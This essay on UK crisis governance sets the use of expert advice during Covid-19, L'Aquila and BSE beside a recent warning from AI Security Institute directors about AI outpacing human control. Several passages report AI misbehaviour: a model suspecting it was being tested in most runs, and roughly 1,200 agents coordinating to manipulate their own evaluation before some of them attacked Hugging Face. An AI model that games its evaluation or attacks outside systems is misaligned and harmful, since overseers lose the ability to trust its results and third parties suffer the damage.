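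| What the directors wrote | Kind of statement | How they expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| AI led 26% of Anthropic's research in August | Finding, from the company | As a plain figure |
| GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85% of runs | Finding, from AISI's tests | As a rate |
| Using AI to build AI is speeding up development | Judgement | "With evidence" |
| Nobody knows how to ensure that a model always acts as intended | Judgement about the state of research | None |
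| AI might build better AI with no human involvement | Judgement about the future | "Highly uncertain" |
| AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it | Judgement about the future | "Believe", "highly uncertain" and "could", with no probability |

The directors carefully separated what they knew from what they feared, but were much less clear about how likely the feared outcome was. Their main conclusion was that AI could outpace control "on the current course", though they remained "highly uncertain". A reader could take that to mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, because "could" is as vague as the "might" that British intelligence analysts try to avoid. The words "on the current course" make the claim a scenario, but the quoted passage includes no date and no indication of what would change the directors' minds. They could have written, with better-founded numbers than these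 invented ones, "We think there is a 20% to 50% chance of this within two years, and would lower it if monitors caught most violations in our next round of tests."

The directors' firmest judgement was that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently does what its developers intend. This is true, but "ensuring" and "consistently" set a very high standard. No airline can ensure that its aircraft never crash, and people fly anyway because crashes are rare enough. How much assurance society should demand from AI is partly a political question. The directors had good reason to set the standard high, given what they thought might go wrong, but in doing so they weighed one kind of error against another, as Rudner said scientists must.

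Burnham read no recommendations from the letter to MPs, and neither Faisal nor ai-monitor reports any. The phrase "on the current course" comes close to one, since it suggests that someone should change course. The AI Security Institute made practical suggestions elsewhere, in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, which covers actions that developers could take and evidence that governments would need. The primer also points out that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

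The AI Security Institute (AISI) is bolder when it addresses companies. In October its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices that AISI considered "most urgently needed", while stating that the institute was not trying to impose requirements. It makes sense for AISI to recommend technical practices to engineers and to leave the prime minister's choices to him. But some practices, such as limits on what a company may automate, would be both engineering and political decisions.

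### How Burnham used the letter

The next day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other House of Commons committees. He read two passages of the letter aloud, kept the words "highly uncertain" in both, and promised to publish it that afternoon, which he did. In the spring of 2020, ministers neither quoted SAGE's advice with its uncertainty intact nor published it the same day.

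Between the two passages he quoted from the letter, Burnham added a sentence of his own, saying that AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that he had stopped quoting by then. Within hours, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed those words to the letter and so presented the prime minister's impression as a scientific finding. Burnham was speaking aloud and probably didn't intend this, but saying that the sentence was his own view would have prevented it.

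The Prime Minister's Office was less careful than he was. Its announcement quoted him as saying that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", but left out the directors' words "highly uncertain". The ABC News headline, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), has "at" instead of "approaching".

Burnham also told the committee that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined, and concluded that "something is changing". That figure concerns people using AI to attack others, and is weak evidence about whether companies are losing control of systems that build other systems, which was the subject of the letter. A listener could easily have taken it as proof that they are, though the two dangers need different responses.

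He then set out four principles for an international agreement. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. He presented these as the government's proposals and the start of a conversation, which is how a minister should present a political decision.

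Later in the same exchange he was vaguer about where they came from. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records him saying that the intervention "has come from the AI Security Institute", as well as from conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The timing suggests that the letter was only part of the reason. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, and he had telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter was dated. Much of the policy was evidently already under way. He was entitled to cite the letter in support of it, but by crediting AISI with the intervention he gave the institute some responsibility for his own choice.

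The findings support some of the four principles better than others. In July, according to ai-monitor, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, spent five days coordinating to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, so a duty to report incidents quickly would not have helped. Experts inside the company might have noticed sooner.

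Burnham's first principle, that AI should do what people want, is harder to reconcile with the advice, because his advisers had just told him that nobody knows how to ensure this. Read strictly, the principle would rule out the most capable models now in use. He presumably meant it as an aim, but the G20 will have to decide how much control is enough, a political question that the directors' wording had partly obscured.

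Liam Byrne, the committee chair who had raised the subject, welcomed the principles and said they echoed a report his committee had published two weeks earlier. He was less sure that companies would cooperate, and told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. ai-monitor praised the letter's sober tone and went further than the letter did, arguing that rules which apply only when a company releases a model come too late, because companies use their best models internally for months before release.

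AISI stands to gain from Burnham's response. It would be an obvious candidate to do the independent checking, and it is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. The warning may still be right, and a government needs people who know the subject to set standards. But AISI will be warning of a danger, proposing the remedy and offering to run part of it, so somebody outside the institute should check whether the remedy fits the evidence.

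None of the four principles would limit how fast companies let AI improve itself. The Straits Times had already carried a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had outlined a plan for such a "speed limit". Burnham may have considered one and decided against it, for reasons many people would share. A published list of options, with the probable effect of each, would have shown the public whether he had.

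## Making the decision and answering for it

Ministers choose among the options, and if the choice turns out badly, somebody will ask who was responsible. The advice may have been poor, or somebody may have garbled good advice before it reached the minister. The minister may have chosen badly, or departments may have carried out a sensible decision poorly.

### Four kinds of responsibility

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Who can call them to account |
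|---|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | The experts and the chair of their group | Other experts, professional regulators, a public inquiry |
| Passing it on faithfully | The chief adviser and the officials who write the minister's papers | Ministers, select committees, a public inquiry |
| The decision | Ministers, usually collectively | Parliament, voters, a public inquiry, and the courts if it was unlawful |
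| Carrying it out | Each department's minister and senior officials | Parliament, the courts, a public inquiry |

Courts, public inquiries and professional regulators judge different things. A court reviewing a minister's decision asks whether it was lawful, not whether it was wise. A public inquiry can criticise anyone, but the Inquiries Act 2005 forbids it to rule on civil or criminal liability. A doctor who advises recklessly may have to answer to the General Medical Council, which can end a medical career, but AI researchers have no equivalent regulator.

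*The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's guide to managing crises from the centre, sets out the current rules for ministers and officials. A Lead Minister, who may be the prime minister, runs the response and usually chairs COBR. The minister's principal adviser is a senior official called the Crisis Senior Responsible Owner, who has to combine specialist advice in a way that "brings out decisions, trade-offs and uncertainties". If it is unclear who should do this job, which is quite likely in an AI incident, the Cabinet Secretary does it until they appoint someone. Officials answer to ministers, who answer to Parliament.

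The guide is less clear about which minister is accountable. It makes the Lead Minister accountable to Parliament for central government's collective response, but it also makes the lead department accountable for that response through its own Secretary of State. The Lead Minister and the Secretary of State will often be the same person. If the prime minister takes charge, though, two people are accountable, and each can refer MPs to the other. COBR could prevent this by recording the name of one accountable minister at its first meeting.

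Advice can be distorted between the expert and the minister even when everyone is honest. Public Health Scotland's advice mostly reached ministers through the Chief Medical Officer. Hallett quotes one of the organisation's directors, Professor Nick Phin, on the risk that people would interpret what they heard and then reinterpret it to fit the question they had to answer. Public Health Scotland also had trouble carrying out decisions. It wrote the guidance for new policies, but ministers had to approve each document, so some guidance may have been out of date before it took effect.

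### Answering for what a minister cannot check

Ministerial responsibility means a minister must explain a decision to Parliament, put right what went wrong and, in serious cases, resign. This is straightforward when the decision depended on values. Johnson told the Inquiry that, after a conversation with Whitty on 28 February 2020, he could see that many of the choices ahead involved moral and political dilemmas "that only elected politicians could take".

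Responsibility is harder to assign when the decision depended on a fact that the minister could not check. Nobody can reasonably blame a prime minister for failing to notice that epidemiologists have the doubling time wrong. The prime minister still has to tell Parliament what happened and correct the error, but any fault lies mostly with the people who made the estimate.

A minister without scientific training can still ask how sure the advisers are, what would happen if they were wrong, and whether anyone disagrees. The minister can also ask to see the papers. In Northern Ireland, the Executive never received the minutes of its own scientific group. Michelle O'Neill, then deputy First Minister, told the Inquiry she was still unsure whether the two chief advisers had been giving their own interpretation of SAGE's work or repeating the views of their counterparts elsewhere in the UK. Arlene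 Foster, then First Minister, thought elected politicians were entitled to see more. There was a good case for that, but Hallett found no evidence that politicians there had asked for the papers.

Ministers answer fully for the values behind a decision and for how hard they questioned the facts, but only partly for whether the facts were right. By that standard, they have a much better defence for their decisions in early March 2020 than for those in the following autumn.

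### The circuit breaker of autumn 2020

SAGE discussed a circuit breaker, or short lockdown, on 17 September 2020. According to the minutes of the *Fifty seventh SAGE meeting on Covid 19*, modelling indicated that two weeks of restrictions like those of late May could delay the epidemic by about four weeks. Four days later, SAGE put a circuit breaker at the top of its list. It thought then that infections might be doubling every seven days, and had high confidence that faster and stricter action would prevent more deaths. Civil Service World's *Ministers accused of 'ignoring own advisers' after rejecting SAGE call* reports SAGE's warning that, without prompt action, the epidemic would grow very large and the results would be "catastrophic".

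SAGE also acknowledged the limits of its evidence. The *SAGE 58 minutes* describe the evidence on the effects and harms of individual measures as "generally weak". They state that policymakers would need to consider the economic effects alongside the epidemiology, and that this work was "underway" under the Chief Economist. An official from the Treasury and one from 10 Downing Street observed the meeting.

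Sunak, then chancellor, had heard some of the argument himself. Johnson's witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists him among those at the meeting with outside scientists on 20 September. Ministers still chose milder measures. When SAGE's advice became public three weeks later, the BBC's *Covid* quoted the communities secretary, Robert Jenrick, as saying the government had taken "robust action" that "balanced" the effect on the economy.

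England went into a four-week lockdown on 5 November. SAGE met that day, and the minutes of the *Sixty-sixth SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2020) put new infections in England at between 58,000 and 83,000 a day, with the epidemic still growing.

Hallett was harsher about the autumn than about the spring. In her statement for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), she called the failure "inexcusable" because by then scientists understood the virus much better, the data had improved and every government had ample warning. According to the summary that East Devon Watch reproduced, Johnson repeatedly changed his mind and should have ordered a circuit breaker in late September or early October. If he had, the November lockdown could have been shorter and less severe, and "might conceivably have been avoided altogether". Cummings, Johnson's former chief adviser, dismissed the report as a mix of "cover-ups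 and rewriting of history", according to the BBC.

The finding that ministers acted too late is convincing, but it is less clear how much a circuit breaker would have achieved. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in October 2020 expected it to work in the short term but doubted its longer-term value, because cases in the spring had fallen much more slowly than they rose. Wales tried a two-week "firebreak" from 23 October, 18 days after its advisers said it needed further restrictions. Wales was back in lockdown before Christmas, although by then the more transmissible Alpha variant was spreading.

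Johnson raised the same doubt in a note on strategy from October 2020, which Hallett quotes. He asked what the government would achieve by "smashing up the economy if we have no idea how many times" it would have to do so. SAGE's estimate from 17 September implied a rough answer. If two weeks of restrictions delay the epidemic by four weeks, infections end the two weeks at the level they had reached two weeks before the restrictions began. If growth then resumes at its old rate, infections return to their level at the start of the restrictions after another two weeks. A government relying on circuit breakers alone would therefore need one for two weeks in every four.

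The objection is weaker than it sounds, because SAGE had not proposed relying on circuit breakers alone. It wanted other measures to slow growth in between, and the time gained could be valuable. The UK approved its first vaccine in December, so each week the epidemic was delayed meant fewer people caught the virus before they could be vaccinated. In September nobody knew when approval would come, but ministers could still have asked how long a delay would need to be to be worth having. Nothing suggests that anyone showed them that calculation.

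### The economic advice that nobody produced

Ministers said they had balanced health against the economy, but they had no estimate of the economic effects. According to Hallett, the Treasury never modelled the losses in jobs or economic activity with or without a lockdown. It had no such estimate for a circuit breaker either. Johnson had received regular economic briefings since June, with a dashboard of indicators, but these showed how the economy was doing, not how it would do under each option.

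In September, the Treasury gave Sunak a briefing paper for a ministerial meeting on the circuit breaker. It called the likely economic effects "catastrophic" and "severe" and advised him to "push back strongly". It did not analyse what would happen to the economy without a circuit breaker, when more people would be ill, more would stay at home out of fear, and a longer lockdown might follow anyway. By October Johnson was writing, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

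Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that there had been no "ready-made tool kit" for a pandemic. Her economists could estimate the effect of single decisions, such as how closing schools would affect parents' work. To estimate the effect of a whole lockdown, they would have had to predict how the virus would spread and how people would behave when frightened, and the Treasury did not think it could construct a credible picture of what would happen without one. This is a serious defence, since a precise figure would have been largely invented. But SAGE's modellers faced much the same uncertainty and gave ranges. The Treasury did not consult SPI-B, the group that advised on behaviour, although it regarded behaviour as one of its main difficulties.

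In *COVID-19 Inquiry Module 2 — Witness Statement*, Sunak (2023) recalls making decisions extremely quickly, with imperfect information and "where all options carried costs". That describes the problem well, but his department's paper gave him the costs of only one option.

Ministers could have made a rough comparison without a model of the whole economy. Assuming a week of lockdown costs the same whenever it happens, a two-week circuit breaker pays for itself on economic grounds alone if it saves, on average, more than two weeks of later lockdown. The November lockdown lasted four weeks, so the circuit breaker would have had to more than halve its length, or more than halve the chance of needing it. It might have failed this demanding test. Ministers might then have justified it by the lives it would save, or decided that those lives did not justify the cost, but in either case they would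 have known what they were choosing.

In June 2020 officials discussed setting up an economic version of SAGE. They dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury already had the expertise, but Hallett considers that confidence misplaced. Several people who worked with the Treasury agreed with her. McLean, who had found serious flaws in one of its models, said she had no confidence in the Treasury's ability to adapt even a simple teaching model of an epidemic. The Treasury has since conceded that it should have used outside experts more.

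### Putting the advice into one paper

In September 2020 the scientists on SAGE described what would happen to infections with and without a circuit breaker, but the Treasury described only what would happen to the economy with one. Ministers could not compare the two options using this advice.

The simplest remedy is one paper in which every adviser assesses the same options over the same period. Under the UK government's Amber Book, papers for COBR should be concise, set out the benefits, disadvantages and risks of what they propose, and make plain what ministers have to decide. The COBR secretariat can refuse a paper that falls short, and it should refuse any that sets out the disadvantages of acting but not those of doing nothing.

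The paper should start with what the government is trying to achieve. The Institute for Government says clarity about immediate goals is among the most important parts of an effective short-term response. For each option, scientists should then estimate how much harm it would prevent, and economists should estimate what it would cost. Lawyers should say whether ministers have the power to do it, when it could take effect and how likely a court is to overturn it. The people who would carry it out should say whether they can. The Amber Book encourages COBR to invite them to attend in person. This is wise because a hospital manager, for example, may know that a plan needs twice as many staff as hospitals have.

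The Crisis Senior Responsible Owner should combine these parts in one paper but keep them distinct. If the chief scientist and the chief economist disagree about how people will behave, the paper should give both assumptions and show whether the choice depends on which one is used. Each adviser should also approve the final wording of their own part, since they answer for its quality and someone else has shortened it.

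The arrangements for this are better than they were in 2020, though the economic part is still the weakest. A standing group called the Senior Analytical Leadership Team now brings together the government's chief scientist, the Chief Medical Officer, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, the National Statistician, the National Technology Adviser and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee. The group could check a joint paper quickly if the Treasury had analysis to contribute. Hallett wants the Treasury to be ready with full analysis, including of the alternatives, from the start of the next pandemic. For an AI incident, the Treasury would need to have a rough estimate beforehand of what a day without card payments costs, because it would not be able to produce one in an evening.

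### Writing down the reasons

The COBR secretariat takes minutes, which record the main points of the discussion and the chair's conclusions. Under the UK government's Amber Book, it does not circulate the minutes to attendees, but it sends out the agreed actions very quickly. Departments therefore soon know what they have to do, but may not have a written explanation of why.

A short record of reasons would fill the gap. In September 2020, Johnson might have signed something like this invented example:

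"We have decided not to impose a two-week lockdown now. SAGE advises that it could delay the epidemic by about four weeks, and that no single measure is likely to reverse the growth in infections. We accept that advice, but we have chosen milder measures because we give more weight to the jobs people would lose in a lockdown now than to the infections it would probably prevent. We do not know what a longer lockdown in November would cost, and the Treasury will give us an estimate by Friday. We will reconsider on 6 October, or earlier if hospital admissions double."

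This record would have taken ten minutes to write. It states the decision and the option ministers rejected, separates the advice from the weight they gave to jobs, lists what they did not know and gives a date they committed to. A complete record would add who took the decision, at what time, which version of the advice they had read and who was to carry out the decision. Without the time, an inquiry will judge the decision by what people learned the next day.

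Writing such a record in September would have made its author notice that half the comparison was missing, and Johnson could have shown afterwards that he had chosen deliberately. Ministers may object that a record like this would be used against them, and by November this one certainly would have been. A worse danger is that ministers will settle everything in private conversation and write the reasons later to suit the outcome. That is difficult to prevent, though it helps if a note-taker is always present. Sir Frank Atherton, the Chief Medical Officer for Wales, told the Inquiry that he had lacked the resources to take full notes of his early informal meetings with ministers.

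The record should also go to the advisers, who in 2020 heard very little about what became of their work. Edmunds said Vallance and Whitty were "scrupulous" about not telling SAGE what ministers had discussed. This protected the scientists from pressure to give convenient answers, but it also kept them from learning which answers had been useful. Hallett quotes Professor James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, saying that its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". In Wales, Dr Chris Williams knew a piece of work was finished mainly because people stopped asking about it.

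Vallance accepted that he and Whitty could have done better, and Hallett wants lead officials to give advisory groups regular feedback. A record of the reasons for each decision would provide much of that feedback without revealing who argued for what in Cabinet. Officials should send it to the advisers after the decision, so that it cannot influence the advice it describes, and add anything the minister misunderstood. If the scientists read that ministers "accept SAGE's advice that a lockdown would end the epidemic", they can correct the mistake the same day.

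### The L'Aquila trial

Advisers in Britain mostly risk criticism and abuse. In Italy, six scientists and an official were convicted of manslaughter over advice about an earthquake.

For months before April 2009, small tremors shook the city of L'Aquila in central Italy. A local technician alarmed people by predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas. On 31 March, members of the national commission on major risks met in the city for about an hour. They considered a major earthquake unlikely in the near future but said nobody could rule one out. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favourable sign because they were releasing energy. Seismologists do not accept that reasoning. In the early hours of 6 April, an earthquake killed 309 people.

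Prosecutors charged the seven men with manslaughter and causing injury through negligence, arguing that they had assessed the risk superficially and given out falsely reassuring information. The prosecutors accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, although newspapers around the world reported that Italy had put scientists on trial for failing to do so. Many people in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor. According to the prosecutors, some of the victims had stayed inside that night because of the reassurance.

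In October 2012 the trial judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven over 29 of the deaths and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested. He agreed that their duty was to analyse the risk rather than predict the earthquake, but found their analysis vague and inadequate. He treated the assessment and the reassurance as a joint failure, so scientists who had said nothing reassuring in public shared the blame for the reassurance. The head of the risks commission and several colleagues resigned in protest.

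In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. It judged their assessment by the science of the time and found no crime in it. It also held that they were not responsible for what the civil protection department told the public. The court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction over some of the deaths because he had reassured people in an interview on scientifically wrong grounds. It cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals and the conviction in November 2015.

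The appeal court judged the quality of the advice separately from how it was communicated, while the trial judge had treated them as one question. The appeal court's reasoning is fairer to the scientists, though perhaps a little generous. People in the city were listening to an official who spoke in the name of science, and an adviser who hears an official misrepresent the science has at least a moral duty to correct him. The official minutes did not help either, because the participants signed them only after the earthquake.

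British officials face the same temptation to reassure, although a conviction for this kind of manslaughter in Britain requires gross negligence, a much harder test to meet than Italy's. The UK government's Amber Book tells communicators to put factual advice before reassurance and to acknowledge uncertainty. An official who changes AISI's "we have found no sign that the agent has spread" to "the agent is contained" has made a new claim and should answer for it personally.

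### When ministers have only hours

The Amber Book includes a model timetable for the second day of a crisis onwards. Officials begin with a short meeting and then gather reports. COBR meets at official level three hours after the start, and ministers meet four hours after that. In the earlier example of an attack that doubles every six hours, ten infected hospitals would become about 22 by the time ministers met. COBR can meet faster, and in the first hours it would have to, but some decisions could not wait even for a quick meeting.

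Ministers can take those decisions in advance. They might agree that if AISI and the NCSC both put the chance of serious harm above a stated level, an official on call may disconnect the affected government systems for six hours. After that, a minister would have to confirm the order or let it lapse. British courts have long accepted, under the Carltona principle, that officials may exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name. The minister would answer to Parliament for the rule, and the official would answer to the minister for applying it properly. This would put the official in a much better position than one who had to guess what ministers would want, as the modellers did in early 2020.

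This works only where the government has the legal power to act. It can switch off its own systems, but it may have no ready power to make a private company suspend an AI agent. The last resort is to make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These require an emergency, an urgent need, measures that are necessary and proportionate, and collective agreement within government. No government has used these powers. Before an incident, ministers should find out which powers they have, because lawyers who first face that question during one will probably be cautious. The UK Government says it has drafted plans for taking decisions in each catastrophic emergency it has identified, and a plan for an AI incident should list the powers available.

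Secret evidence makes it harder to hold ministers to account. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the prime minister, might tell COBR that a hostile state was behind an attack without being able to reveal how it knew. The need to protect a source does not justify hiding how ministers weighed hospitals against businesses, so ministers could write the record of reasons in two parts. The open part would give the decision, the values behind it and the date for reconsidering it, and say that ministers had relied on secret evidence. The closed part would describe that evidence and how reliable it was, for the parliamentarians on the Intelligence and Security Committee, who have access to classified material.

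The company may also act before the government does. It could suspend its own agent, perhaps rightly, and cut off a hospital that depends on it. The company would answer for that to its customers, its regulators and the courts, but not to Parliament. Ministers would answer for what they did next, including whether they asked the company to restore the hospital's service, and for letting the hospital depend on a system that someone else could switch off.

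Responsibility would be hardest to trace if a minister phoned the company and asked it to suspend the agent. The company could later say the government had told it to, and the minister could say the company had decided for itself. To prevent this, an official should listen to the call and send the company a written note within the hour, stating what the minister asked for, why, and whether the company was free to refuse.

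## Publishing the advice and speaking beside ministers

For the first two months of the Covid-19 emergency, the public could not read ministers' reasons or the scientific advice behind them. SAGE published no minutes or papers and did not name its participants. Hallett records that Vallance said the "established practice" was to release minutes only once an emergency was over. Officials also worried about security and wanted to let ministers consider their options in confidence. The Cabinet Office, not SAGE, decided whether to publish.

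### How SAGE's papers became public

Vallance started the process that ended the secrecy. With the Cabinet Office's approval, the first batch of papers came out on 20 March 2020 and a second followed on 30 March. The government named the participants who had agreed to be named on 4 May, and published the minutes of every meeting so far on 29 May. After that, minutes and papers normally appeared within two weeks, unless ministers were still considering the policy or publication would have endangered national security.

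By then Sir David King, the government's former chief scientist, had convened a rival group of scientists called Independent SAGE, which published reports and held weekly public briefings. Professor Susan Michie of University College London told the Inquiry that SAGE's initial secrecy was the main reason for forming the group. In an October 2021 statement, Independent SAGE said it was also formed because official advisers and the government had agreed with each other too readily.

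Independent SAGE's members do not all describe its purpose in the same way. Yates, a member, writes in *The Lack of Transparency about COVID Science Will have Cost Lives* that the group existed to explain the science openly, not to challenge SAGE, and that the two mostly agreed. Vallance thought it "slightly odd" for people on SAGE's behavioural subgroup to join a group he believed existed to challenge the government's own. The name probably encouraged that view, since it implied that the official SAGE was not independent. If SAGE had published its advice from January onwards, there would have been much less reason for a second group.

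### What publication achieved

Yates argues that secrecy led to deaths. He thinks outside scientists would probably have spotted SAGE's mistake about the doubling time if they had seen the minutes.

He may be right, but the two-week rule that SAGE later adopted would have been too slow. Under that rule, the 16 March minutes, which contained the mistake, could have appeared as late as 30 March, a week after the lockdown began. Infections that double every three to four days grow 11- to 25-fold in two weeks. For outsiders to correct an estimate in time, advisers have to publish it within a day, even if the full minutes take longer.

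Publication also made it easier to see who had decided what. When SAGE's advice on a circuit breaker came out on 12 October 2020, anyone could compare it with the milder measures ministers had chosen three weeks before. The next day Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, called for a circuit breaker. This put ministers under pressure, but only after they had made their choice, and they could have defended that choice by publishing their reasons.

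Publishing advice before ministers have decided is harder to justify. They would have to explain why they had not yet followed it, and might adopt a bad recommendation to avoid the argument. A reasonable rule would be to publish the advice at the same time as the decision, or after a week if ministers have not decided, because by then they have in effect chosen to wait.

Vallance told the Inquiry about another drawback, a "chilling effect" that made people reluctant to bring work to SAGE. He attributed it either to the publication of minutes or to colleagues joining Independent SAGE. Yates replies that the minutes were closer to a summary than a transcript. That is a good defence of publishing the minutes, which did not record who had argued for what, but a weaker defence of publishing an unfinished paper with its author's name on it.

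### Threats to the scientists

Some advisers faced threats, harassment and assault as well as criticism. In June 2021 two men harassed and assaulted Whitty in a London park, and he needed close police protection for nine months. People threatened to cut the throats of Van-Tam's family, and the police asked him in the middle of the night whether the family would move out for a few days. Newspaper photographers waited outside scientists' houses. Professor Devi Sridhar, who advised the Scottish government without pay, received death threats and told the Inquiry she did not know whether she would take on the role again.

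openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told* reports Wainwright's evidence that publication increased the abuse. He still thought it was right to publish SAGE's papers, and saw the problem as publishing no other advice alongside them. Secret minutes would have done little for Whitty and Van-Tam, who were on television constantly. They might have protected less familiar scientists, and Whitty, who thinks publication should be the default, warned that naming participants may sometimes do more harm than good.

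An advisory group can publish its reasoning without names, but the public also needs to know about conflicts of interest, especially in AI, where many of the experts have worked for the companies involved. For the first few weeks, a notice could say that two of the nine participants had worked for the agent's developer in the past three years. The names could follow once the police had advised on the risk to participants. The UK Government says that SAGE's participants already receive security advice and access to wellbeing services, and promises to review their terms by 2027. AISI's outside advisers would need the same protection.

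### Publishing the economic advice too

Hallett recommended that in a whole-system emergency all four governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice, along with the minutes of expert groups, as soon as possible. She allowed exceptions for good reasons, such as national security, personal safety, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege.

Governments varied greatly in how much scientific advice they published during the pandemic. Wales published nearly all its technical group's documents from May 2020. Scotland published short summaries of its advisory group's meetings from the start. It published no full minutes until November, and almost none of the group's papers. Northern Ireland published none of its scientific group's minutes.

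Publishing the Treasury's advice would have shown that ministers were considering more than science, and that the Treasury's paper on the circuit breaker was one-sided. Officials who expect publication may put less in writing, but they may also take more care to write something they can defend.

In its March 2026 reply, the UK Government supports openness but does not commit to publishing economic advice. Much of the reply concerns guidance for the public, such as prepared health advice for a national power cut, which is useful but is not the advice ministers receive. The Government says the Government Office for Science will try to publish SAGE advice as soon as practicable, but leaves the government of the day to weigh the risks of sharing information against factors including the nature of the emergency, how mature the advice is, and public opinion.

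The first two factors are sensible, because advice can change within hours and some facts may be dangerous to publish in a novel emergency. Adding public opinion is worrying, because a government is most tempted to hide advice when the public would dislike how it has used that advice. Hallett's exceptions would be harder to abuse because they depend on identifying a specific harm from publication.

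### Standing beside ministers

Most people learned about SAGE's advice from televised press conferences rather than its minutes. Johnson or another minister usually stood between two scientists or doctors, so viewers could reasonably infer that the advisers agreed with the policy, or even that the science required it. McLean told the Inquiry that this arrangement added to the misconception behind "following the science", because nobody there represented the other kinds of evidence. An economist presenting proper estimates beside them would have shown viewers the trade-off.

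The press conferences let reporters question the experts directly, and let experts add qualifications that the minister had left out. But the minister controlled the event. On 28 May 2020, reporters asked Whitty and Vallance about a journey that Cummings had made during lockdown. Johnson stopped them from answering, saying that he wanted to keep them out of politics, and Whitty agreed that they did not want to be drawn in. But two days later, Van-Tam answered a similar question, saying that the rules applied to everyone.

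The public had good reason to want an expert's answer on whether the Cummings affair would make other people less willing to follow the rules. That question was partly technical, while the question of whether he should have kept his job was political. A minister who stands beside the experts can decide on live television whether to treat a question as technical or political.

It would be better to hold separate briefings on the evidence and the decision. In an AI incident, AISI and the NCSC could first explain what had happened and how sure they were, and take questions on the facts. A minister could then announce the decision and the reasons for it, with someone present who could explain its drawbacks. The experts need to have heard the discussion they describe. In Scotland, Professor Jason Leitch, the National Clinical Director, was one of the main people explaining the advice to the public,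 but he was not a member of the advisory group and only observed some of its meetings.

### What an adviser may say in public

In October 2009 the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed Professor David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, had said in a published lecture that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, ecstasy and LSD. He had also criticised ministers for putting cannabis in a stricter legal class against the council's advice. Johnson argued that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Several members of the council resigned in protest.

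Nutt's statement about harm was mostly technical advice, although ranking drugs by harm also takes value judgments, such as how to weigh deaths against addiction. How severely the law should treat cannabis was a political decision, and ministers could reasonably consider what message a change in the law would send. Nutt was entitled to an opinion on the law too, but his research gave that opinion less authority than his statement about harm.

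The government published principles in 2010, partly in response to the dispute, and they are now an annex to the UK Government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021). Under these principles, independent advisers may publish their research, speak to the media and state their advice publicly even when it appears inconsistent with government policy, subject to normal confidentiality. They must make clear in what capacity they are speaking and respect ministers' right to consider more than the scientific advice when making decisions. Ministers should not criticise or reject advice before it is published, and should explain their decisions publicly, especially when they depart from the advice.

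These principles would have protected Nutt's comparison of drugs fairly well. They are less clear about his criticism of the policy, because they also require both sides not to undermine mutual trust, and each could have accused the other of doing so.

The principles do not cover civil servants, so the chief advisers who stand beside ministers are less free to contradict them than a university professor who attends SAGE. The same limit applies to AISI's staff. Its directors would normally have needed permission to publish their letter of 29 November, and the public could read it because Burnham released it. If a minister misrepresented AISI's findings, its staff could object privately, but they might have to rely on outside experts to correct the minister publicly. Ministers could fix this by giving AISI's directors standing permission to correct factual errors about its work. That would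 let them say "We did not say the agent was contained", but not "ministers should have suspended it".

### The mistake of reassuring people about beef

BSE shows why advisers need to be able to correct reassurance as well as alarm. In 1989 Sir Richard Southwood's scientific working party told the government that the risk of BSE to humans was remote, but that the implications would be extremely serious if that was wrong. For years, ministers and officials repeated the reassurance much more than the warning. In 1990 the Chief Medical Officer said that everyone could eat beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the likely cause of a new, fatal brain disease in people.

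A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips found in 2000 that the government had not lied, but had believed the risk was remote and feared an overreaction. The inquiry still judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake, which left people feeling betrayed when the truth came out. The government had also failed to tell those enforcing the precautions about the possible risk. A slaughterhouse worker who constantly hears that beef is safe has less reason to take care when removing the spinal cord, even though removing it is what makes the beef safer.

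A reassurance should state what it depends on. "Beef is safe" should have been "We think the risk is small, provided slaughterhouses remove the most dangerous parts, and we may be wrong." Phillips also wanted advisory committees to publish their advice and reasoning, but twenty years later SAGE kept both secret at the start of the pandemic.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

The government's caution about publishing advice in novel emergencies is much more persuasive for AI than it would have been for Covid-19. Publishing SAGE's minutes could not help the virus, but a hacker or an AI agent with internet access could read a published assessment of a weakness and use it.

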